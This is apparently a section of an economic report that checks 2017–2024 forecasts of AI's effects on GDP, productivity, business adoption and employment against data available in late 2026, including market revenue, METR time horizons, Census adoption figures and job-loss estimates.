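The economists' overall forecast is about half a percentage point above most official and private forecasts for 2025–29. They expect TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year in that period, up from a recent average of 1.0 percent. This is a much smaller speed-up than Aghion and Bunel estimated by analogy with past technologies, although many of the economists drew on the same history. They emphasised the decades of delay before electricity and computers raised productivity, and also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of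 chips and energy.

AI experts and economists differ most about the long-run effects of rapid progress. In that scenario, AI experts forecast economic growth of 5.3 percent a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years, while economists forecast 3.5 percent, which would take 20 years. Yet both groups' median forecast of TFP growth is 2.5 percent. AI experts may expect much more investment than economists do, or some may have answered the two questions inconsistently.

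Economists and AI experts each disagree among themselves more than the two groups differ from each other. Under rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent growth for 2045–49, and the typical AI expert gave 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Contrary to Cunningham's earlier argument, Karger and colleagues found that differences in long-run forecasts came mainly from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

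In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the respondents who forecast the fastest growth expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Several economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Growth models differ on these same points, so pooling the respondents' answers doesn't resolve the disagreements.

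Medians also don't reflect unlikely but extreme outcomes. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance of 2.3 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 20 percent growth has a median forecast of 2.3 percent but an average of about 4.1 percent. A government planning for AI should therefore look at the whole range of forecasts as well as the median.

The sample also calls for caution, because only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and location but couldn't adjust for unmeasured differences in opinion. Professional forecasters also have a poor record of predicting changes in productivity growth, as their 2007 forecasts showed.

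Karger and colleagues told survey respondents to count an AI ability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They didn't specify how much further the cost would fall or how demand would respond, so each respondent had to judge both. Two respondents could therefore accept the same scenario but forecast very different growth because one imagined AI costing as much as a human worker and the other imagined it costing a hundredth as much.

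## AI forecasts of 2017 to 2024 against the evidence of 2026

We cannot yet score most AI forecasts made between 2017 and 2024. In 2017 PwC predicted that AI would make world GDP up to 14 percent higher in 2030. McKinsey gave no date for its estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, and the task-based forecasts of 2024 run to about 2034. But some market forecasts imply a figure for 2026, and the task-based forecasts rest on assumptions about capability and adoption that we can compare with current data.

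### Revenue from generative AI

In June 2023, the research group Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the generative AI market would grow by 42 percent a year, from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion in 2032, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT to Fuel $1.3 Trillion AI Market by 2032, BI Report Says* (2023). Constant growth at that rate gives $163 billion for 2026. A series in Statista's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) revenue worldwide from 2020 with forecast until 2032* reaches about the same total in 2032 but rises faster at first, to nearly $128 billion in 2024. Constant growth from 2024 to the 2032 total would give about $228 billion for 2026.

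Most of this market was hardware. *Generative AI Revenue Will Reach $1.3T in 2032* attributes 85 percent of the $40 billion market in 2022 to computing infrastructure for training models and 10 percent to infrastructure for running them. Software and services made up the other 5 percent, or $2 billion. So we need to check infrastructure spending separately from sales to users.

Bloomberg Intelligence's infrastructure forecast was much too low. Companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is four to six times what the forecast implied for the whole market. Some of this spending may fall outside the forecast's definition, but even if only half of it counts, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least two.

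The closest figure for sales to users is the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which reached an annual rate of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The forecast could have included that much only if software and services grew from 5 percent of the market to about half or two-thirds of it in four years, so this part of the forecast was probably too low as well. It would have looked quite different a year earlier, when the two companies were earning only about $19 billion a year.

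Bloomberg Intelligence has since raised its forecast for 2032 twice, in 2025 to $1.8 trillion and in 2026 to $2.3 trillion, according to the trade publication Structured Retail Products. The original $1.3 trillion could still be too high. Companies are building data centres for sales they expect to make later, and they could stop building as suddenly as telecom companies stopped laying fibre after 2000.

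Forecasters disagree about the current size of the generative AI market. MarketsandMarkets' *Generative AI Market by Software, Modality, Application* puts it at $71 billion in 2025, while the Bloomberg forecast implied at least $115 billion for that year. Both forecasts project growth of 42 or 43 percent a year, but MarketsandMarkets starts from the smaller figure and so reaches $891 billion in 2032, compared with Bloomberg's $1.3 trillion. Anyone who scores these forecasts in 2032 will first have to decide what to count as part of the market.

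### What models can do

Acemoglu based his estimate of task exposure on what the language models of 2023 could do. The best-known measure of progress since then is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit METR. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and METR measures length by timing skilled people on the same tasks.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

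The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true value of a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

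METR's tasks are self-contained and fully specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may not be able to do 27 hours of an employee's work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project.

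Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between the length of tasks AI models can complete on benchmarks and in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

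Models are weakest where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, even though AI can now do far more of the easy ones than he assumed.

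### How many businesses and workers use AI

In September 2023, 3.7 percent of US businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent.

Most of that jump came from the new wording, but adoption has kept growing since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share of businesses answering yes to the broader question rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, a rate of about 8 percentage points a year. Lichtenberg puts the latest figure at 25.0 percent, 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

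Even this series has a break, because since October 19, 2026, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the change to an executive order. He also calculates from the earlier data that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four.

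A larger share of workers than of businesses report some AI use, but many workers use it rarely. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Another study involving Gallup found that 28 percent used it at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

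In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, far more than in the Census survey, which includes many very small businesses and asks only about the past two weeks. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

AI use is also narrow within occupations. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched about 790,000 public, work-related ChatGPT conversations to tasks in O\*NET. People used AI for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4 percent of occupations. A similar study of Anthropic's data found 4 percent. Both figures probably understate present use, and the conversations in the newer study came from older models.

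### Checking the inputs of the task forecasts

The table compares assumptions in the task forecasts with this evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence by late 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of work is exposed (Acemoglu) | Models can do much longer tasks than in 2023 | Too low |
| 23% of exposed work is worth doing with AI (Acemoglu) | AI prices have fallen steeply, but other costs are poorly measured | Probably too low |
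| AI cuts labour costs by 27% where firms use it (Acemoglu) | Newer models save much more time on some tasks | Too low for some tasks, untested for whole jobs |
| 23% or 40% of firms use AI after ten years (Filippucci and colleagues) | 25% of US businesses use it after two years | The lower figure looks too low |
| Firms using AI become 30% more productive at every exposed task (Filippucci and colleagues) | Most executives report no gain | Too high so far |
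| 60% of work is exposed, and half of that is worth doing with AI (Aghion and Bunel) | Use is still far below these levels | Untested |
| AI won't transform science within ten years (Acemoglu) | AI has begun to speed up research | Doubtful, but the economic effect is untested |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on labour savings. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. Changing models cut the time by 45 percent, more than the 27 percent saving Acemoglu assumed from using AI at all. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the task suited AI well because a program's speed is easy to measure.

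The adoption assumption is harder to assess because the Census question changed. Measured by the older, narrower question, about 10 percent of US businesses had adopted AI by late 2025, short of the OECD economists' 23 percent. Adoption had been rising by 3 points a year, and at that pace it would reach 23 percent around 2030, several years before the ten-year forecast ends.

Adoption has brought much smaller gains than the OECD's method would suggest. With Arnon's 40 percent exposure, the method gives

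0.25 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.03

so AI should already have raised US productivity by about 3 percent. Yet nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The formula assumes that a firm using AI gains on every exposed task, when in practice a firm may count as a user because a few employees write emails with it. An assumption that was too low for adoption and one that was too high for the gain per adopter partly cancel out.

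### Investment, jobs and productivity so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reviewed the evidence available by about June 2026. It found a boom in data-centre investment but only small effects on employment and productivity. Demand for equipment such as memory chips had raised prices enough to increase headline inflation. So AI's clearest economic effects were coming from companies building it rather than companies using it.

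US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP, according to the Goldman Sachs figures. The increase adds less than that to GDP because imported chips count as American investment but not as American output.

Data-centre construction has also created jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment exposed to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than trend since 2022. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but this count omits companies that only stopped hiring. As of June, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI.

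In a Census survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. The rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases. Carollo and colleagues found some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations.

Forecasts of job losses remain much higher. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the US jobs that AI could displace to over 9 percent, or about 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Losing that many jobs at 11,000 a month would take more than a century. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the monthly figure is a net loss and many displaced workers would find other jobs. Still, the forecast implies that displacement will become much faster.

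US labour productivity growth has picked up since late 2019, but the timing suggests that AI did not start the increase. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mainly to factors that predated the spread of generative AI. The adoption data fit this explanation. In September 2023, more than halfway through the period since 2019, only 3.7 percent of businesses were using AI in production.

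Even if this argument is right, AI could be contributing to growth now by replacing earlier causes that have faded. The newest figures are also stronger than those available to Carollo and colleagues. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau had first estimated 3.6 percent.

One quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Productivity was up 2.4 percent from a year earlier, almost the same as the average since 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the figure before the revision. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. A falling labour share is one of Nordhaus's signs of an acceleration, but the share was already falling before generative AI.

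Official data could easily miss a productivity gain of the size that current AI use suggests. If the 28 percent of employees who use AI weekly each saved one hour of a 40-hour week and spent it on equally productive work, output per hour would be 0.7 percent higher. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that gain would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The latest revision alone changed the estimate of the past year's growth by 0.3 points.

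### Small effects or long lags

One reading of this evidence is that AI's effect on productivity will stay small because bottleneck tasks limit the total gain. If Acemoglu is right, AI will add only about 0.35 percent to US GDP over the next three years. We would also expect most firms to keep reporting no productivity gain, even as more of them use AI.

The other reading is that businesses need time to reorganise, as factory owners did with electricity. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is more than the 1.16 percent Acemoglu expects AI to add to GDP over ten years. The OECD forecast in 2024 that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would give 1.2 to 2.7 percent over three years.

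Carollo and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They expect large and lasting productivity effects and think most labour market changes are still to come. The executives' predictions are weaker evidence, because people who have paid for AI have a reason to expect it to work.

Aggregate productivity data may not settle the question within three years. The executives' forecast is only about a third of a percentage point a year above Acemoglu's, and professional forecasters have misjudged productivity growth by a full percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing industries should reveal a difference sooner. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms already use AI, so if the delay is the main reason for today's small effects, productivity growth should rise in those industries first.

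Small effects in 2026 don't yet support the low ten-year forecasts, because the high forecasts also allow for small effects at first. Computers also added little to growth before the boom of the late 1990s. The table applies a hypothetical S-curve to the ten-year TFP gains forecast by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel. The curve starts in 2024, with AI's gains doubling each year at first and reaching half their ceiling in the seventh year.

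| TFP gain since 2024 | 2026 | 2029 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.02% | 0.14% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.17% | 1.5% | 6.8% |

The two forecasts differ tenfold throughout, but in 2026 the difference is only 0.15 percent of output, which is too small to detect. By 2029 it is more than 1 percent. Other curves would give different dates, and neither paper predicted the curve used here.

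Current use may even be ahead of Acemoglu's low forecast. The example assumes that weekly users save an hour. Multiplying its 0.7 percent by labour's share of costs, as his formula does, gives a TFP gain of 0.4 percent, more than half of the total he forecast for ten years.

The evidence counts against forecasts that required large gains by 2026, but the Goldman Sachs forecast of 2023 did not require them. In its historical precedents, productivity accelerated when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. If US adoption, as measured by the broad Census question, keeps rising by 8 percentage points a year, it will reach half of businesses around the end of 2029.
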